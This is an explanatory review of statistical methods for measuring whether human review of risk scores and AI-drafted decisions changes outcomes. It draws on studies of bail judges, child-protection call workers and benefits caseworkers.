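# Testing whether human review changes outcomes when generative AI drafts the decision

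## How researchers tested human review of risk scores

Human review of AI output, also called human oversight or keeping a "human in the loop", means that a person examines what an AI system has produced and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and companies rely on it. With generative AI, the person often reviews a draft of text, code or a decision, such as a reply to a patient, a change to a program or a letter refusing a benefit.

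Most methods for testing whether human review of AI-drafted decisions changes anything come from research on an older technology, the risk score. A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from a person's records to rank how likely an event is, such as a missed court date or a child's removal from home. A judge or caseworker sees the score, or a recommendation based on it, and then decides.

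After a human review, an organisation usually has a signature, a click or a log entry on file. This shows that a person was present, but not that they made a difference. A judge who studies every file and agrees with the algorithm each time leaves the same record as one who agrees without studying any. Overrides are slightly more informative. A judge who rejects a fifth of the recommendations has changed some decisions, though possibly for the worse.

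### The counterfactual

Review made a difference if the outcome differs from what would have happened without it, which statisticians call the counterfactual. In the usual notation, each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if it receives some treatment and Y(0) if it does not, and the effect of the treatment on that case is Y(1) − Y(0). The treatment might be a person's review, or the display of a recommendation to that person. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so the effect on a single case is unknowable. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, call this problem by its standard name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore estimate average effects, using one group of cases to stand in for what would have happened to another.

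It is hard to find a fair comparison group. Suppose a county finds that defendants missed court more often when the judge overrode the tool's recommendation than when the judge followed it. The judge may have chosen badly, or may have overridden mainly in hard cases, where any decision-maker would have had poor results. Comparing offices that bought a tool with offices that did not has the same flaw, since the buyers may have been better run to begin with.

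A randomised experiment would solve this, but courts and child-protection agencies often cannot run one, for practical or ethical reasons. Researchers can instead use a quasi-experiment, which relies on variation that nobody chose for its likely results, such as a cutoff in a statute, a duty rota, an installation date or a software bug. If nobody sorted the cases with their outcomes in mind, the groups should be alike on average, and researchers can treat a difference in results as an effect.

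### Three standard designs

The **threshold design** is what economists call regression discontinuity. Cattaneo and colleagues say it can't be used without a score, a cutoff and a treatment. Every case with a score at or above the cutoff gets the treatment, and no case below it does. The researcher plots the average outcome against the score, fits a curve on each side of the cutoff, and measures the vertical gap between the curves at the cutoff. The key assumption is that cases just above and just below the cutoff are comparable in every relevant way except the treatment. This assumption fails if people can influence which side of the cutoff a case falls on. For example, an official who knows the cutoff is 14 might lower a 14 to a 13. It also fails if something else changes at the same score. Even when the assumption holds, the result applies to cases near the cutoff and may not apply to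 the rest.

**Reviewer-assignment design.** In 1932 criminologists in New Jersey found that the most severe trial judge in their data imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to that courtroom, and the most lenient 33.6%. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) opens with that example and counts at least 136 studies that have since used such differences. The researcher first computes each judge's propensity, such as the share of defendants the judge detains, then checks whether defendants assigned to stricter judges had different outcomes later. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in propensity gives the effect of detention. In a hypothetical example, one judge detains 60% of defendants and another 40%, and the first judge's defendants are 4 percentage points less likely to hold a job a year later. Detention then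 lowers employment by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, among the people whose detention depended on which judge they were assigned.

That calculation depends on three assumptions. First, the assignment of cases to judges must be as good as random, which it is not if some judges specialise in certain charges. Second, the judge must affect the outcome only through the decision under study, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Chyn and colleagues give the example of a judge who also rules on court-appointed lawyers: if a lawyer changes the outcome, the estimate mixes the lawyer's effect with that of the decision. Third, a stricter judge must detain everyone a more lenient judge would detain, which is called monotonicity. The design usually measures how a decision affects people, and it must be adapted to measure how good the decision-makers are.

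A **staggered rollout** is a form of difference-in-differences in which some units, such as offices or counties, receive a tool early while others wait. The researcher subtracts the change in the waiting group from the change in the early group over the same period. If errors fall from 10% to 6% in offices with the tool and from 10% to 9% in those still waiting, the estimated effect is a fall of three percentage points. The key assumption, called parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. *How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (2026), a labour-economics paper that uses the method, writes this as E[Y(0)] = α + β, where α is a fixed level for each unit and β is a change over time that all units share. The assumption fails if managers send the tool first to offices where errors are already rising. *Comparative Evaluation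 of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) lists further conditions common to the current estimators: no unit has the tool at the start, no unit gives it up after receiving it, and units do not change their behaviour much in anticipation.

### How far a recommendation moves a judge

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky's bail procedure to combine a cutoff with a start date. Bail is the set of conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. From March 2011, a pretrial officer in Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points on a fixed checklist, mostly about criminal history. The officer then telephoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the defendant's risk level (low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13, high for 14 or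 more) but not the points themselves.

On 8 June 2011, a new law attached recommendations to the risk levels. It recommended lenient bail, meaning release without a requirement to post money, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

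Albright assembled about 131,000 cases and began with a difference-in-differences analysis, using high-risk cases as the comparison group. The design was simpler than a staggered rollout because it had only one start date. Relative to the comparison group, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points among cases that now carried a recommendation, an increase of about half from a base of 31%. The two groups had moved together before the law, which supports the parallel-trends assumption, although the data cover less than three months of that period.

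After the law, defendants just under a risk score of 14 received lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than defendants just over it. But the label the judge heard also switched from moderate to high at that score, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction jumped from around 40% to 60%, so the gap can't be attributed to the recommendation alone. Both of those differences already existed before June 2011, when the gap in lenient bail at the cutoff was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, on a base of 16%.

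Officers and judges did not have to discuss the risk level before the law, but afterwards they did. Part of the 6.2-point increase might therefore come from judges hearing a level they had previously ignored. Albright estimated the size of that part using the other cutoff, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in lenient bail at that cutoff was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). Applying that figure to the upper cutoff puts the effect of the recommendation alone between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for marginal cases. The 80% is uncertain because the two-point difference behind it is not statistically significant, and the calculation assumes that judges used the levels equally often at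 both cutoffs. However, a separate check also suggests that the recommendation itself had an effect. Among people arrested for misdemeanours with no risk factors, where a judge would have learned nothing from hearing "low risk", lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 points from a base of 66%.

The effect is strikingly large, given that the recommendation was computed from a risk level most judges already heard and that they could set it aside with a word or two. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if the state recommended it. The results fit that explanation, but they would look similar if judges had simply read the statute as an instruction.

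Albright measured deference, the extent to which an AI output moves the reviewer's result towards itself. The outcome was the bail decision, so the estimate doesn't show whether the extra lenient decisions were good ones. To find that out, a researcher has to use what defendants did next to compare the judges with the algorithm.

### Overrides compared with the algorithm alone

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) made that comparison using 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release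 to detain. Still, judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

A judge may override an algorithm because they want to release more people than its designers did, or because they think it has misjudged who is risky. Only the second reason tests the judge's skill. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by holding the release rate fixed. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they compared misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among those defendants with misconduct among the people an algorithm would have released if it chose the 85% with the lowest scores.

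The obstacle is that nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, an instance of what researchers call the selective labels problem. Some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail because a judge had overridden it. This is where the duty rota came in. The court runs around the clock, and judges rotate through shifts, so which judge a defendant meets is close to chance among people arrested at about the same time. The method has three steps:

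1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. For each judge, record the share of them released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Draw a line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone in the group would reveal its true misconduct rate, and the line estimates what that judge would have found.
3. Repeat for many cutoffs, which yields the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate that the real judges chose.

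For all defendants together, the line reaches a misconduct rate of 14.7% at full release. The actual rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%. At face value, the judges' selection led to a higher misconduct rate than releasing everyone would have.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm and found that 90% did worse when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random. The 90% estimate has a standard error of 6.1 points, which is small enough to conclude that a large majority did worse than the algorithm. The standard error on the 69% estimate is 14.1 points, so the true share could be anything from about two-fifths to nearly all.

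The finding does not depend heavily on the extrapolation. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient real judge, and assumed the worst or the best about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still underperformed. Without the rota, they could only have placed the share of underperforming judges between 0% and 98%, by assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have offended. Their method also does not require the monotonicity assumption, which is that judges all rank defendants alike and differ only in strictness. Judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates, which should not happen if that assumption holds.

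A more serious objection is that judges may have had aims other than reducing misconduct, but the law in that city allowed detention only for risk of misconduct. The result also barely changed when the researchers weighted offences by their social cost (91% of judges underperformed) or looked at missed court dates and new arrests separately. The same comparison would be much harder to interpret in settings such as sentencing, where officials may legitimately weigh several aims at once.

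The better-performing 10% of judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other 90%, and on similar defendants. They seem to have differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The differences also persisted, with a judge's results in the first half of the period predicting results in the second. So a count of overrides cannot identify a good reviewer, and an average over all reviewers can hide the few good ones. However, bail judges in this city worked under conditions poorly suited to careful review. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

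### Reviewers facing wrong scores

When someone calls the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers a score from 1 to 20, which a model computed from administrative records. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the report.

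Some of the software's live database queries then began returning zeros instead of the correct counts. For a time, workers saw scores that differed from the ones the model should have produced, usually slightly but sometimes by a lot. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recognised that the fault had created a test that no agency could ethically have set up on purpose. They recomputed the correct scores and examined 11,802 reports to see which version the workers' decisions followed.

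Workers' decisions matched the correct score more closely than the displayed one. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the others. Among those screened in, investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest, so the workers' suspicion was well founded. When the screen wrongly showed the flag that required a supervisor's approval, workers screened in 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases.

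That last pair of figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Wrongly flagged cases were less risky than correctly flagged ones, so the rate would probably be lower even if workers relied heavily on the flag. A better comparison is with unflagged cases of the same true risk. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) made this comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a re-analysis by the same team under nearly the same title. They used a regression that held constant the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. The finding about underestimated risk held up comfortably, but the finding about false flags did not. Workers screened in wrongly flagged cases more often than similar unflagged ones, and investigators were less likely to find that those cases warranted action. Only 41 cases fell into that group, so the result only hints that workers deferred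 to wrong flags. Such deference would make sense, because workers could freely ignore a low score but had to persuade a supervisor before ignoring a flag.

Fogliato and colleagues also concede that the fault did not affect cases at random. They could partly predict from a case's characteristics how far its score would be off, so the affected cases may have differed in ways that a worker would notice anyway. This limits what the study can show about how strongly a wrong score influences a worker, but it does less to weaken the narrower conclusion that workers were not blindly following the scores they saw.

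De-Arteaga and colleagues point to working conditions to explain why these reviewers did comparatively well. Call workers had heard the call themselves and could open the underlying records, which still held the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. Another possible reason is that they gave most scores little weight. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and attended to extreme ones. In data like Allegheny's, a reviewer who ignores a mid-range score will look much like one who has caught an error in it.

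### What the score made possible

All of these studies depended on features of the risk score that a letter or a piece of code from a generative system may not have.

Because a risk score is a single number, it puts all cases in one order. Angelova and colleagues could therefore adjust the algorithm's cutoff until its release rate matched each judge's. A score also lets researchers compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, although this threshold design is not always usable. Fogliato and colleagues rejected it for Allegheny County because the model's inputs were so coarse that cases on either side of a cutoff could differ in important ways.

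A fixed rule turned the risk score into a recommendation. In Kentucky, a score of 13 led to a recommendation of lenient bail and a score of 14 led to no recommendation, for every defendant and every judge. Albright could also limit the study to a period when the checklist didn't change. If officials had adjusted the formula during that period, a shift in bail decisions might have reflected a different mix of recommendations.

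The decisions were binary, such as whether to release or detain a defendant, or whether to screen a case in or out. Bail has finer gradations, but the researchers could collapse them into two options without losing much. With only two options, they could tell when a decision was an override and what would have happened otherwise. For example, a defendant the judge detained would otherwise have gone home.

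Anyone with the inputs could compute the recommendation for every case, including cases where nobody saw it. Kentucky's records held only the risk levels, so Albright rebuilt the points from their components. In Allegheny County, the researchers scored calls from before the tool existed and found that workers had screened in 65% of the cases that would have met the supervisor-approval rule, compared with 77% once the tool was running. They could not recompute the faulty scores because neither they nor the county could reproduce the bug, but they could calculate what would have happened without human review. At the same overall screen-in rate, using the scores alone would have led to investigations of 66% of the reports involving Black children and 51% of the others. Workers who saw the scores screened in 62% and 53%, respectively.

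## Choosing what reviewed drafts are compared with

People who ask whether human review matters may have either of two comparisons in mind. An organisation asking whether it still needs its reviewers should compare the reviewed result with the unreviewed draft, meaning the draft as it would take effect if nobody changed it. An organisation asking whether the AI tool was worth buying should compare the reviewed result with the unaided decision, meaning what the same person would have decided or written without seeing any AI output. The difference in outcomes is the effect of review in the first comparison and the effect of assistance in the second.

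In potential-outcome notation, each case has three possible outcomes, of which at most one occurs:

- effect of review = Y(reviewed) − Y(draft)
- effect of assistance = Y(reviewed) − Y(unaided)

The two effects differ by Y(unaided) − Y(draft), the gap in outcomes between the person working alone and the AI working alone. Unless that gap is zero, an estimate of one effect is a wrong estimate of the other.

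Either effect can be large while the other is zero. Suppose caseworkers in a benefits office get 25% of decisions wrong on their own, the AI's drafts are wrong 10% of the time, and the caseworkers sign every draft unchanged. Assistance has cut the error rate by 15 percentage points, and review has had no effect on it. In another office, the caseworkers get 8% wrong on their own, the drafts are wrong 20% of the time, and review brings the error rate back down to 8%. Here review prevents 12 errors in every 100 cases, but the office's error rate is the same as it was without the AI.

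The two effects can also have opposite signs. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Some caseworkers also saw suggested answers from a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers had fixed in advance. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got 76.3%. Assistance added 27 points, but these caseworkers would have scored about 20 points higher by accepting every suggestion. With the weakest chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, caseworkers scored 57.1%, so they had much less to lose by departing from the suggestions. The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so the loss from review may be smaller in a real office, where caseworkers can open the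 policy manual.

Most experiments measure only how AI assistance affects people's performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This figure does not estimate the effect of review, because the better of the two is a harder standard than the unreviewed draft. The shortage of AI-alone measurements partly reflects the inclusion criteria. Vaccaro and colleagues included a paper only if it reported how people performed unaided, which would exclude a study that compared only reviewed and unreviewed drafts.

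### Human alone, human with AI, AI alone

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare decisions made by a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone. The difference between human with AI and human alone is the effect of assistance, and the difference between human with AI and AI alone is the effect of review. They worked out how much can be learned about both effects from a single experiment.

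The data come from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores each arrestee's risk from age, charges and criminal history. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to leave jail, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Judges (in this county, court commissioners) saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

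The method makes three assumptions:

1. *Single blinding.* Showing the recommendation affects the arrestee's later behaviour only by changing the judge's decision. This is a form of the exclusion restriction.
2. *Unconfoundedness.* Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, chance determines which ones come with a recommendation.
3. *Overlap.* Every kind of case has some probability of coming with a recommendation and some probability of coming without one.

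The method also requires that one case's treatment not affect the judge's decision in another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. They did not have to assume anything about how judges decide, so a judge can act on a defendant's manner in court, or on anything else missing from the data, without biasing the comparison.

Randomisation guarantees unconfoundedness and overlap. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the trial's design also guarantees single blinding, but that claim seems too strong. According to the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the prosecution and defence lawyers also received the assessment, and the recommendation covered the level of supervision as well as bail. The analysis records only the choice between cash bail and a signature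 bond. If a judge kept the signature bond but added regular check-ins because the tool recommended them, the arrestee's behaviour might change while the recorded decision did not. This probably matters little in Dane County, where outcomes barely differed between the two halves of the trial. It would matter more for a drafted letter, which can influence its reader through its tone and level of detail as well as its decision.

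### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The selective labels problem that Angelova and colleagues faced arises here too, because court records show how an arrestee behaved on a signature bond only if the judge granted one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in machine learning, and describes an older medical counterpart, verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients, those patients' results can make a cheaper test look more or less accurate than it is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem well beyond criminal justice, especially where officials screen people in or out.

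Because of selective labels, the records in the bail trial show only one of the two mistakes a judge can make. They show when someone given a signature bond then commits a crime (a false negative), but not when someone given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it (a false positive).

Randomisation provides a way round this. Because chance divided the cases, the share of arrestees who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is the same in both halves, apart from sampling error. Each of those arrestees either got a signature bond, which is a true negative, or got cash bail, which is a false positive. The two shares therefore add up to the same total in each half, and if one rises the other must fall by the same amount:

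FP(shown) − FP(not shown) = TN(not shown) − TN(shown)

Suppose that without the recommendation, judges grant signature bonds in 70 of 100 cases, and 15 of those arrestees offend while 55 do not. With the recommendation, they grant 74, and 16 offend while 58 do not. False negatives rise by 1. True negatives rise by 3, so false positives fall by 3, and total errors fall by 2. Researchers don't need to know how many people on cash bail would have offended to calculate this. They can therefore estimate the difference between the error rates with and without the recommendation, even though they can't estimate either rate.

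The AI-alone system is harder to assess because a judge decided every case in the trial. If the judge granted a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail, the records show which of them was right. If both chose cash bail, their error rates don't differ. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, which made up 7.4% of the cases where judges saw the recommendation. If all of these arrestees would have offended on release, the judge was right every time, and if none would have, the tool was. Each case is an error for either the judge or the tool, so it can shift the difference between their error counts by two. The difference in error rates therefore lies within a range at most about 15 percentage points wide.

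This experiment therefore gives a single number for the effect of assistance but only a range for the effect of review. The range narrows as judges override the tool less, and if they never override it, the effect of review is exactly zero.

On 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges a tool's recommendation made no statistically significant difference to their error rates. Following the recommendation alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, but they adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. The Dane County comparison used the tool as configured, and it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in 25%. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a tool can rank people well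 and still have its cutoff in the wrong place. The Dane County data favour judges over the tool if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, they don't establish which is better.

The same method can assess an AI system that took no part in the trial, as long as researchers can compute its answer for every past case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, the risk tool's inputs for each arrestee and prompted it to choose between release and cash bail and explain the choice. Llama 3's choices would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions, with no clear difference in false negatives. This is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and the researchers report only one prompt, which called for cash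 bail when the risks were "too high" without defining a threshold. Because the model gave only a yes-or-no answer, researchers also can't adjust a cutoff to see whether the extra cash bail came from poor judgement or a strict standard.

The technique is more useful than the finding. An organisation that stores its case files can run a new model on old cases and put bounds on how the model's unreviewed decisions would compare with its staff's. But it can't learn from those files how staff would have reviewed the new model's drafts, because staff never saw them, just as no Dane County judge saw an answer from Llama 3.

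### Agreement and deference

The Dane County data also show that an agreement rate can be misleading on its own. It is the share of cases in which the final result matches the AI output, whatever the reason, so it can be high even when reviewers never defer to the AI. The counts below come from an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| | Judge not shown the recommendation | Judge shown the recommendation |
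|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Agreement | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases. Judges who had not seen it made the same choice as the tool in 69.9% of cases, because they were looking at much the same facts. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. That difference, rather than the 75.5% agreement rate, measures deference, since most of the agreement would have occurred without the recommendation.

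The 5.6 points are a net figure. If seeing the recommendation led some judges to decide against it, more decisions changed than the figure implies. An overall count of outcomes would have hidden even the net change. With the recommendation, judges imposed cash bail more often where the tool recommended it (52% of cases, compared with 43% without) and less often where the tool recommended a signature bond (11%, compared with 15%). These shifts almost cancelled out, so judges granted signature bonds in 74.4% of all cases with the recommendation and 74.8% without it.

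Decisions can shift without changing what happens afterwards. These cases are about 40% of the full trial, in which Griffin and colleagues also found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among arrestees with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, the share who received a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all arrestees in the group with the tool were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Griffin and colleagues' best guesses are that the tool predicted risk poorly in this county and that bail did little to deter anyone. They estimate that the type of bail could change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees.

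That estimate shows a limit of the three-system framework. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, and that accounting for both generally requires stronger assumptions. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, derive conditions under which data can support scoring each decision against what would have happened under the alternatives. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite that work as a way to extend their framework beyond yes-or-no decisions. Applying the framework to drafted text would probably require such an extension.

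Organisations that use generative AI usually have only the equivalent of the 75.5%. Their logs may show that reviewers sent three-quarters of drafts unchanged, but not what the reviewers would have written themselves, because the drafts were meant to save them that work. The reviewers may have agreed with the drafts, deferred to them or not read them. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by recording people's own answers first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have the person's prediction from before they saw the AI's. Even then, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't measure reliance in cases where the person's first answer already matched the AI's advice. Some field data do include an unaided group. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues had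 Colorado adjudicators write questions for benefits claimants both with and without a model's help.

The unreviewed draft is easier to recover, because software can save it before anyone edits it. But its outcome may still be missing. For example, a patient who receives the edited reply never reacts to the original. This is the selective labels problem again. It disappears if the outcome of interest is correctness and an expert can check it, such as by testing a benefits decision against the rules. The expert can then grade both the draft and the final version of every case.

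### An identity for errors

If every draft and every final result is either right or wrong, the effect of review comes down to simple accounting:

final error rate = (1 − catch rate) × draft error rate + errors the reviewer introduces

The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects. The last term is the share of all drafts that were correct until the reviewer made them wrong. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40% of those but introduces errors in 1% of all drafts. The final error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 1% = 7%, which is 3 percentage points lower than without review.

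Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more than they introduce, as in this example, where they correct 4 points and introduce 1. That condition becomes harder to meet as drafts improve. If only 2% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer behaves exactly as before, they correct 0.8 points and still introduce 1, so the final error rate is 2.2%, slightly higher than without review. But the identity gives all errors equal weight, and a reviewer who gets a few minor details wrong may be well worth keeping if they also catch the one draft that would have cut off someone's income.

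It also doesn't show whether the catch rate will hold steady, and some evidence suggests that the rate depends on what the reviewer sees. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Sonnet answered 65.3% of them correctly. Groups of three people, working without AI and answering by plurality vote, were right on a further 12.7% of the questions but wrong on 15.5% that Sonnet got right. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the groups' answers would therefore give 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5% correct.

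When people instead chose among up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But the catch rate, which is their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong, fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points, which reduced introduced errors from 15.5 points to about 11. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions are observational, so differences between the groups of raters could account for part of the change.

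## Which risk-score designs still work for drafts

Threshold, reviewer-assignment and rollout designs all need some cases or staff to go without whatever the researcher is studying. Many organisations still meet that condition, because they use AI drafts for only part of their work or have given the tool to only some of their staff. A bigger problem is that drafts vary in more ways than risk scores do. Two letters can differ at once in what they decide, how they explain it and how kind they sound. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building a Better Lawyer* that earlier studies of AI in the legal system mostly dealt with one-dimensional outputs such as risk scores.

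A result for one form of AI assistance may not hold for another. In an experiment by Nielsen's team, 206 law students analysed legal complaints. AI highlighting of the text cut the time they needed by 30% with no loss of measured quality, while a one-sentence AI summary made no difference.

### Thresholds in routing rules

A threshold design can't use the draft itself, because a drafted refusal has no score that makes it a near miss for a grant. But it works again if a score decides what happens to the case before or after drafting. What the score decides also determines which effect the design estimates:

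- If simple cases get an AI draft and cases above a complexity cutoff go to staff without one, the jump in outcomes at the cutoff estimates the effect of assistance.
- If drafts above a confidence cutoff go out automatically and the rest go to a reviewer, the jump estimates the effect of review.
- If payments above a certain amount get a second reviewer, the jump estimates what the second reviewer adds to the first.

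The confidence cutoff is the most useful of these for an organisation deciding whether to keep its reviewers, and it doesn't require anyone to work without the AI. But the organisation can learn little from the result about drafts far below the cutoff, where the system's confidence was lowest and review may matter most.

Staff don't always follow a routing rule. They may ignore a draft they were given, or paste a case into a chatbot when they weren't given a draft. The cutoff is then "fuzzy", meaning that crossing it changes the probability of working from a draft by less than 100 percentage points. Researchers divide the change in outcomes at the cutoff by the change in the share of staff working from a draft. Suppose that share rises from 10% to 70%, and the error rate falls from 12% to 9%. Working from a draft then lowers the error rate by 3/0.6, or 5 percentage points, in cases where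 the rule determined whether staff used one.

A date can also serve as the score. In January 2013, Travis County, Texas, went from giving judges no risk assessments to giving them assessments for 75% of defendants. Nielsen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Sloan and colleagues that used this change and found that release without money bail rose and pretrial detention fell. The same approach suits a drafting tool with a launch date if staff start using it promptly and nothing else changes that week.

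### Rules with many inputs

Many routing rules have no single cutoff. An agency might order an AI draft only if the claim is small, the file is short and the claimant has never appealed. If a machine-learning model does the routing, the boundary between cases that get a draft and cases that don't may be too complicated to draw.

Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, get round this by calculating how often the rule would have made each choice for cases almost identical to the real one. They call the result the approximate propensity score. Let A(x) be the probability that the rule orders a draft for a case with inputs x. For a fixed rule this is 0 or 1, and for a rule that includes a lottery it can lie in between. The score p(x) is the average of A over a small ball of points around x, as the ball shrinks towards nothing. In practice, the researcher does the following:

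1. Rescale the inputs so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. For each case, pick many random points close to its inputs, run the rule on each point, and record the average probability of a draft.
3. Drop every case with an average of 0 or 1, since the rule treats all of its near neighbours alike.
4. Among the remaining cases, use the rule's actual choice as the source of variation in who worked from a draft, while holding the average constant.

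Two cases with a score of 0.5 are both on the boundary, so which side each fell on should be unrelated to how it would turn out. The last step also includes the division used for fuzzy thresholds, so the method still works when staff depart from the rule.

Narita and Yata tried the method on US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government allocated by a formula with several inputs. In a simple regression, each additional $1 million was associated with 5.58 more hospitalized COVID-19 patients. After they controlled for the approximate propensity score, it was associated with 1.03 to 4.08 fewer. Narita and Yata conclude that the funding had little or no effect on hospital activity.

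The central assumption is that the researcher knows the rule and can run it on any inputs. That is easy for a written rule, but an agency whose vendor updates the router every month must keep each old version. The rule must also affect only whether staff get a draft. If cases without a draft also go to a more senior team, the estimate mixes the effect of the draft with the effect of seniority.

### Regenerated drafts

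A cutoff on a draft's own score is also weak because staff can ask for another draft. Suppose a checking program scores each draft from 0 to 100, the office sends drafts scoring 80 or more without review, and staff can press "regenerate" as often as they like. A case whose first draft scored 62 may end up with one that scores 81. The cases just above the cutoff then include some that passed on the first draft and some that staff regenerated until they passed, while those just below include cases where staff gave up. The two groups may differ in difficulty, or in how patient the staff were, so they no longer make a fair comparison.

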